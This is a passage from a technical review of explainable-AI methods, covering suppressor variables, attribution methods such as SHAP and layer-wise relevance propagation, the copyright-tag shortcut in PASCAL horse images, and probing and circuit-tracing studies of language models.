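| SHAP | Per example | Moderate |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Per example | Moderate |
| LIME | Per example | About 0.6 |
| Permutation importance | Dataset | About 0.6 |

FIRM measures how much the model's average output changes with the value of one feature. PatternNet and PatternAttribution apply the correction inside a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one example.

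Moving from the whole dataset to single examples doesn't solve the problem, because both levels have good and bad methods. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also scored highest on individual images, but their explanation for each image closely matched the average over all images. This worked because the same pixels were important in every image.

The benchmark tests whether a method identifies the pixels associated with the class. Permutation importance measures how much the model relies on each pixel, so its low score doesn't show that it measures reliance badly.

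*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives exact formulas for a similar problem with two features. Only the first feature contains the signal, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the second, the suppressor. Whenever that correlation isn't zero, permutation importance, SHAP, LIME and several other methods assign importance to the suppressor. For example, with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give a permutation importance of 1.91 for the first feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. FIRM and the corrected weights give the suppressor exactly 0 because they account for correlations in the data.

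### Suppressors in single predictions

The heartbeat example shows how SHAP assigns nonzero values to a suppressor. Take a measurement with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, where the prediction is 1. If the SHAP calculation draws missing values from the whole dataset, x₁ gets +3 and x₂ gets −2. If it draws only values that fit the known feature, x₁ gets +1.25 and x₂ gets −0.25. The value for x₂, the heartbeat channel, is closer to zero in the second version but does not reach it.

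Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the correction to single predictions of nonlinear models. They illustrate the problem by adding a suppressor to a version of XOR:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d.

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. An ideal classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The gradient of this product is s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃. The suppressor x₃ therefore gets credit in almost every example, and often more than either x₁ or x₂.

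Their method, PatternLocal, works like this:

1. Fit a linear model to the classifier's predictions around the example, as LIME does.
2. Take the training data, giving more weight to examples close to the one being explained.
3. Calculate the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output on those data.

In the XOR example, this gives credits proportional to s₂, s₁ and 0, so it removes the suppressor and keeps the interaction. The calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although the paper presents the result as true for a neighbourhood of any width. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated and vary by about the same amount, so the correction hardly changes anything. Explaining one prediction therefore still requires information from a fairly wide range of other examples.

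Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64 by 64 images of simple shapes, with smoothed background noise acting as a suppressor. It clearly beat the other explanation methods when the classes followed an XOR rule or the shapes moved and rotated. But in the moving-shapes test with smoothed noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better, even though they use no information from the classifier. PatternLocal also located artificial lesions in brain scans better than LIME in the examples shown. The team tuned each method's settings using the known answers for validation images, which nobody has for a real problem. PatternLocal also needs enough similar training data, and a given position must mean roughly the same thing in every image.

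### Formal criteria for a correct explanation

Whether crediting a suppressor is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to establish. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised 2026) that researchers usually invent explanation methods without ever defining the problem they solve. Haufe and colleagues want developers to start from what users need to know, state it as a formal requirement, and test methods against that requirement, using both theory and data where the answer is known.

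They propose one such requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features associated with the target. They consider it necessary but not sufficient for finding causes of disease or checking a model against expert knowledge.

Read strictly, the requirement also excludes features that are informative only through interactions. In the XOR example above, x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the class, so PatternLocal violates the requirement by crediting them, even though they are the right features to credit. Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that looking at features one at a time isn't enough.

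Their solution is to use causal knowledge. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood sugar test, against the doctor's instructions. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. In the example, 15% of patients do, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Given a reading of 125, a patient who ate nothing almost certainly has diabetes (99.8%), while one who ate 100 grams almost certainly doesn't (below 0.01%). The SHAP values therefore show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. Someone could misread this as a sign that carbohydrates protect against the disease.

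Martin and Haufe change the Shapley formula so that the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. If someone set the blood sugar reading to 125 by hand, it would no longer carry information about breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast wouldn't help predict diabetes, and breakfast would get a value of 0. This method requires knowing what causes what, which data alone generally can't establish.

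Some explanations may fail for reasons unrelated to suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that importance scores for images depended mainly on visual structure, not on the statistical association between the features and the target. Haufe and colleagues add that some features absent from the training images still got credit.

### When a suppressor belongs in the explanation

When the model is the object of study, the ordinary methods are defensible because the suppressor is part of how the model works. If the heartbeat sensor in the first example fails and always reads 0, the model predicts y + d, and its squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than predicting 0 every time. An engineer needs to know about this dependence, and the corrected weights would hide it. The doctor in the diabetes example also needs to know about breakfast to interpret the reading.

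In their 2021 benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on a model can be useful for debugging, but argue that nobody can interpret it without knowing how the features are correlated. They suggest that researchers could report only features that both influence the model and are associated with the target. This would suit a search for disease markers but leave out the heartbeat channel and any feature that is informative only in combination with other features.

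An auditor who looks only at the weights can also go wrong. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing a difference between the sexes that is unrelated to performance. The heartbeat formulas can describe the second case if y is performance, d is the attribute, and x₁ is a test score that depends on both. With x₂ in the model, the predictions are independent of the attribute. If the auditor deletes x₂ because of its weight and retrains the model, the new predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the attribute.

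## Horse photographs: finding a shortcut by explaining single images

The auditor of a hiring model knows which attribute to check, but a model whose inputs are pixels may rely on something that nobody has thought of as a feature. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) explained predictions for single photographs and found that one of their classifiers recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

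The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images in 20 classes that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. Bach and colleagues studied two models. The first, a Fisher vector classifier, measured small patches all over an image, summarised the measurements in a long list of numbers, and applied a linear support vector machine to the list. The second was a deep neural network that had learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection, before the team trained it further on PASCAL photographs.

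The table gives their average precision on test images, which is high when a model scores images of a class above other images.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The network was much better overall, but the two models were almost equally good at finding horses.

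### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To see what each model used, the team applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It divides the score for a class among the pixels:

1. Run the image through the model and record the activation xᵢ of every neuron.
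2. Treat the score for the class as the relevance of the output neuron.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed.
4. Add up the shares that each neuron receives, and repeat step 3 one layer further back until every pixel has a share.

If neuron i feeds into neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the rule is

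Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

A tiny example network has three inputs: a tag (x₁ = 2), a horse's outline (x₂ = 1) and grass (x₃ = 1). Two hidden neurons compute h₁ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 8 and h₂ = x₂ + 3x₃ = 4, and the score for "horse" is h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 10. The hidden neurons contribute 8 and 2 to the score, so those are their relevances. The tag contributes 6 of the 8 units in h₁ and the outline 2, so they get 6 and 2 of its relevance. The outline contributes 1 of the 4 units in h₂ and the grass 3, so they get 0.5 and 1.5 of its relevance.

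| Input | Share from h₁ | Share from h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Outline | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The relevances add up to the score. The gradients used in the mutation study would be 3, 2.5 and 1.5 here.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, dividing by their sum, 0.1, gives them 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance. One remedy adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the multiples shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance disappears. Bach and colleagues used this version for the Fisher vector classifier because it gave the best heatmaps, although the pixel scores no longer add up exactly to the prediction. For the network, they also used a version that divides positive and negative contributions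 separately.

The Fisher vector heatmaps were tested by replacing parts of the images with random content. Starting with the parts the heatmaps marked as most relevant lowered the model's score faster than replacing parts in random order, so the heatmaps contained information about the model.

### The tag in the corner

For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers then searched the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse images, which came from the same horse-themed website.

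A heatmap like this is only a reason to suspect the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the suspicion by editing images.

| Image | Tag | Fisher vector classifier predicts a horse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Original tag | Yes |
| Same horse | Removed | No |
| Sports car on a meadow | None | No |
| Same car | Added | Yes |

Removing the tag hardly affected the network's prediction.

Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem because tags were about as common in the test images as in the training images. Within this collection, the tag was a good predictor of horses. Testing on held-out images protects against patterns that occur in the training images by chance, but not against a pattern that runs through the whole collection.

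Ranking the raw pixels would probably not have revealed the shortcut either. In a table of gene activity, each column holds measurements of the same gene, but the pixel in the lower left corner may be part of a letter in one photograph and grass in another. A tag is also a pattern across many pixels, so the brightness of a single pixel is weak evidence of whether a tag is present.

Averaging the heatmaps works better. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap for horses was also bright in the lower left corner, because the tags were nearly always there. But someone still had to look at individual photographs to find out what was in that corner. If the tags had been in different places, averaging would have blurred them, as it did the sails and bows of the ships.

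The Fisher vector classifier had a similar weakness with boats, which it recognised mainly by the water below them. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why it learned such shortcuts and the network mostly didn't. The classifier computes separate features for different areas of the image, so it can easily give weight to something that is always in one corner. The network had also learned from many more varied pictures of animals and objects.

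### Spectral relevance analysis

Looking at thousands of heatmaps one by one takes too long. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many clusters there are.
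5. Look at some images from each cluster.

Step 4 uses the matrix L = D − W. The entry Wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D lists each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate cluster. For example, if four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real clusters usually have some links between them. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the large jump after the second value still indicates two clusters.

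The analysis found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other surroundings, by the tag in upright photographs, and by the tag in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves or the network's heatmaps didn't separate the tagged images, so the four clusters reflected how this classifier worked, not just which pictures looked alike.

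Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the method produces this summary without any human interaction. The clustering is automatic, but a person still has to recognise that a bright corner contains a copyright tag and decide that a tag is a bad reason to predict a horse. The tag was already known by then, so finding it again was a test of the method.

The method then revealed a problem nobody knew about, this time in the deep network. The network needed square images, so the team had padded the photographs by copying pixels from their edges. The padding in aeroplane photographs was often plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat such borders as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

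To confirm this, they made the images square in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for the aeroplane photographs, and filling the borders with random noise lowered it most. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue borders raised the score. The effect was larger for about 3,800 wide photographs, which needed padding at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, which needed it at the sides.

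Like the grouping of people by their SHAP values in the mortality study, SpRAy covers a whole dataset without reducing it to one average.

### Randomisation tests

People tend to trust a heatmap that highlights the right object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such heatmaps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

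Plain gradients passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data.

Some other methods had mixed results. When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, random weights scramble the signs of the pixel scores, but the outline of the object remains visible. For example, if the input is a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is, so the heatmap always shows the digit.

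This matters for LRP because its ε version gives the same scores as gradient times input in a common type of network whose neurons have no added constants. In the tiny network above, for example, the relevance of the tag is 3 · 2 = 6. A heatmap in the shape of a horse is therefore weak evidence that a network used the horse. The evidence about the tag is stronger because editing the images changed the predictions.

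*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the weight test's results depend on the data. Its experiments use images of two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the correct object and passed the modified test. So a failure on ordinary photographs doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), from a group that includes developers of LRP, also criticises the test. But researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model and reports that the heatmaps changed a lot when the weights were randomised. This shows that the heatmaps depend on the model, which is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

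### Looking for an unknown shortcut

The horse case suggests that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut that nobody expected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this more generally by planting artefacts in images and training models that relied on them. They tried scores for input features, scores for concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially for artefacts that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Scores for input features sometimes also pointed to an artefact that the model didn't use.

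This is good evidence that the horse case was unusually easy. The tag was small, readable and nearly always in the same place, so anyone who looked at the bright corner of the heatmap could see what was wrong. The padding was less obvious, and the researchers missed it until they clustered the heatmaps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious signal with explanations of models that don't, and argues that some of the methods may be effective even when the signal is unknown. But a difference between the two sets of explanations is most useful to someone who has both models, and an auditor usually has only the suspect one.

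### A theorem about feature scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at certain tasks. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the example.

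Suppose a user wants to know what happens to the prediction if one feature changes by up to δ, and has to choose between two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only that feature's score. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second behaviour, and specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first, each for the least favourable model. For any way of using the score, the theorem states that

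specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the baseline data includes values of the feature more than δ away from its current value. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within δ of that value with straight-line pieces outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

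A model with one feature shows why the result holds. The feature has a value of 0 in the example and 1 in the baseline.

- Model A predicts x from −0.2 to 0.2, then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1.
- Model B predicts −x from −0.2 to 0.2, then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1.

Models A and B both predict 0 for the example and −1 for the baseline, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in the feature raises model A's prediction and lowers model B's. The user asked about small changes, but the score depends on how the example differs from the baseline.

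This is a worst-case result, and trained models might rarely behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tables of data and three image datasets. They tested whether feature scores could predict either the direction in which a feature moved the output or the output's sensitivity to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images.

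The image experiments tested small changes to single pixels, which is different from testing whether a model uses a whole copyright tag. The theorem does extend to groups of features, but it doesn't cover the Fisher vector heatmaps, because the ε rule isn't complete. Those heatmaps could still be unreliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 when a feature changes by up to 0.05. By their formula, n random trials have a sensitivity of

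1 − (1 − 2 · 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ,

which is 92% for n = 5, with no false alarms. But for ten features that may change together, the number of trials rises to about 20,000. Removing the tag from a horse photograph is a test of the same kind, and it took only one trial because the heatmap had already suggested what to change.

Another approach scores groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring groups can succeed, and presents a network that learns the groups during training. Scoring groups seems to suit images better, since a tag or a horse covers many pixels.

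### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, that study compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

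Some disagreements between explanation methods arise because they measure different things. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks learning to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. As the networks learned this, LRP assigned the tunnel more and more relevance, but gradients assigned it none. The researchers took this as an advantage of LRP, but gradients measure only the effect of small changes to the input, so the result doesn't show that the gradients were wrong.

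Sarpong and Commey conclude that no explanation method is free of assumptions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that different methods agree more often, and treats explanations as one signal among several for debugging. More agreement would make the results less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Researchers still have no generally accepted way to decide which method is best. *NObSP* (2026) notes that no single measure of quality is neutral between families of methods. When *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compared two methods on about 1,480 examples, two measures favoured one method, three favoured the other, and several showed no clear difference.

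### From one photograph to the whole collection

The researchers needed single images to discover the tag, because nobody had listed it as a feature to test. They then needed the whole dataset to measure how much it mattered. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network detected similar shares of both.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that the classifier relied "mainly" on the tag may be true of the tagged photographs, but only about a fifth of the horse images had the tag. Removing every tag could therefore make the classifier miss at most about a fifth of the horses. The classifier also used riders and hurdles to recognize horse images.

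The hurdles show that a comparison across the dataset can mislead too. Both models found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps indicated that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles as a clue. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Horses jumping hurdles often face the camera, and that pose may have made them easier for the network to recognise. Editing out the hurdles would be a stronger test of whether each model relied on them.

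*UNMASK* (2026) describes a systematic way to check a suspected shortcut in text classifiers. It takes examples that contain the cue but belong to a different class from the one the cue suggests. If the model predicts the suggested class significantly more often for these than for examples without the cue, the method tests the cue further with altered texts. For the horse classifier, this would mean comparing photographs of other things with and without a tag. The PASCAL collection has few suitable photographs because the tags appear mostly on horses, so a researcher would have to add tags to other pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the car. Doing this for hundreds of photographs would show how often the tag alone makes the classifier predict a horse.

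## Language models: selecting internal units by their average usefulness

The pixels in the horse photographs made poor features because the same pixel can show something different in every picture. Neurons inside a trained network are better candidates. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces a number called its activation at every token. If researchers record the activations over many texts and label each text with some property, such as whether it is in French, they get a table with the neurons as features and the property as the target, and the classical selection methods apply. Researchers also select learned directions, which combine many neurons, so "unit" below means either a neuron or a direction.

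### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited each probe to k neurons to see how few were enough. They did the following for every property and every layer:

1. Record each neuron's activation on labelled text. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average the activations over the passage.
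2. Score the neurons and keep the best k.
3. Train a logistic regression on those k neurons and test it on new text.
4. Repeat with different values of k, from 256 down to 1.

They tried several ways to score neurons. The simplest is a filter that takes the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the property. Another is mutual information, the filter from the XOR section. An embedded method ranks neurons by their weights in a probe with a lasso penalty. They also added a method much like recursive feature elimination and, for small k, an exact search for the best subset. Both start from a shortlist made by the mean-difference filter, so they can miss a suppressor, whose average activation is the same with and without the property.

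The team tested more than 100 properties, including programming languages, parts of speech and the occupations of famous people, on seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the middle layers, one neuron was often enough to identify the context, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron to zero increased prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, though not for every property. Some properties had their own neuron only in larger models, while others split into more specific properties.

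In early layers, by contrast, the team found single neurons that almost perfectly separated a compound such as "social security" from other pairs containing one of the two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons isolated "social security" almost perfectly, because few other phrases activated all three. Researchers call this superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

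A high score can therefore say more about the test data than about the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged tokens that have the property and recall is the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings.

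Suppose, for example, that a neuron fires on 1,000 title tokens and 1,500 heading tokens in a collection of a million tokens. A researcher tests it on all the title tokens and 9,000 randomly chosen other tokens, of which only about 14 will be from headings. The neuron's F1 score for detecting titles is 0.99, although 60% of its activations in the full collection are on headings.

The team also corrected other labels by looking at individual activations. The neurons it had selected using athletes' names fired on most words about a particular sport, except for the "hockey" neuron, which seemed to be about Canada.

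### Probes on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned directions, with only a few directions active at a time. Many neurons don't correspond to a single concept, so researchers use these directions as units instead, hoping that each one does.

If that hope is right, a probe that uses a few well-chosen directions should do well when training data are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mostly with the model Gemma-2-9B. The researchers selected the 16 or 128 units with the largest difference in average activation between the two classes, then trained a lasso-penalised logistic regression on them. They compared this with probes trained on the model's ordinary activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours,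 boosted trees and a small neural network.

The team chose the best probe for each task on validation data and measured it on test data, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, the team chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help when training examples were scarce, with as few as two, or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

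A single unit detected the phrase "living room" with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French. The unit didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It had ranked highly because the training texts were all in English.

Earlier work had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it could depend on how the probes were compared. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, the autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use the highest activation over all tokens, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, through a learned weighting. The all-token tests used 60 datasets, so the last difference comes from only a few of them.

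The autoencoder units did help to find faults in the datasets. In a task of telling whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, one of the best units fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, so punctuation was a shortcut, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. But the team could also find this fault by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most.

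Later results mostly support the negative conclusion. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true components are known. Logistic regression detected these components with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, so noise in real data can't fully explain why autoencoders do worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes still did well when important parts of the autoencoder were random and untrained. Some of an autoencoder's tens of thousands of units will match almost any concept by chance, just as some genes match shuffled labels.

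*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that positive and negative studies need not contradict each other, because they select different units, use different classifiers, combine tokens differently and compare against different probes. Researchers still use both filters. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects units by mean difference, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mutual information and repeats the selection within each round of cross-validation, which avoids the mistake in the early cancer studies.

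### Attribution graphs for single prompts

A probe shows that a unit carries information about a property, but not that the model uses it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces one response to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of units that are rarely active and easier to interpret. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million units.
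2. Run the original model on the prompt. Copy its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and add error terms wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the units and connections that have little influence on the response.
5. Group units with similar meanings by hand.

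The contribution of a source unit s to a target unit t is

A = aₛ · w,

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The contributions to a unit add up to its input. Step 4 typically removes about 90% of the units while losing 20% of the explained behaviour.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the path through Texas, they suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated California units instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". An average over many questions about capitals would probably rank the Texas units low, because few would involve Texas.

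The researchers worked on one prompt at a time partly because the replacement was not accurate enough on its own. For a smaller test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The corrections in step 2 make the outputs match exactly, but each prompt needs its own corrections. Even then, the replacement may reach the same output in a different way, so the researchers also intervene in the original model.

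The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. The choice of units is also open to dispute. Ameisen and colleagues found their learned units much easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and traces circuits directly through neurons.

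### Connections that hold for every prompt

Part of each connection's weight is the same for all prompts, so in principle researchers could map these fixed weights once instead of making a graph for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found most of the connections hard to understand. Millions of units share the same channels, so two units can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect on what the model does.

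Their remedy was to adjust each fixed weight V using average activations over a large dataset:

adjusted weight = V · E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ],

where E is the average and aₜ is the activation of the target unit. Three constructed pairs of units show what this does.

| Pair of units | V | E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ] | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together, by coincidence | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly active together | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
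| Never active together, because one suppresses the other | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The adjustment removes the meaningless connection in the first row, but it also gives a high score to a tiny weight and erases the suppression in the last row. Suppression can be essential. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, units that represent familiar names suppress units that represent being unable to answer. Graphs for single prompts can miss this too, since they normally include only active units. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

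The fixed weights also leave out connections that depend on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs for single prompts. The units can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no unit was active on all twelve.

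The global approach did work for addition, where the researchers could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they kept only units active on these sums, most connections made sense. For example, units for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed into units for numbers ending in 5. This suggests a summary over many prompts is easier to interpret when all the prompts belong to one narrow task.

### Averaging circuits over prompts

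Most research on circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, ranks connections over a whole dataset. Researchers score every connection on each example, average the scores, and add connections from the highest-ranked down until the circuit reproduces most of the model's behaviour. Even on a narrow task, averaging can hide differences between examples.

In a much-studied task, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct answer is "Mary". To test a circuit for this task, researchers replace the activations outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains. The original study reported 87% for its circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that other reasonable ways of replacing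 the activations could give scores above 100% or below 0%.

The score also depended on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Calculating per prompt also gave much higher scores on the real data, where a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

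Tests sometimes give conflicting results because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny hand-built model in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but setting it to zero destroys information the model needs. Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

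Even a high average score doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
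|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it combined parts of the two separate circuits. Only 2% of its connections were in neither of those circuits.

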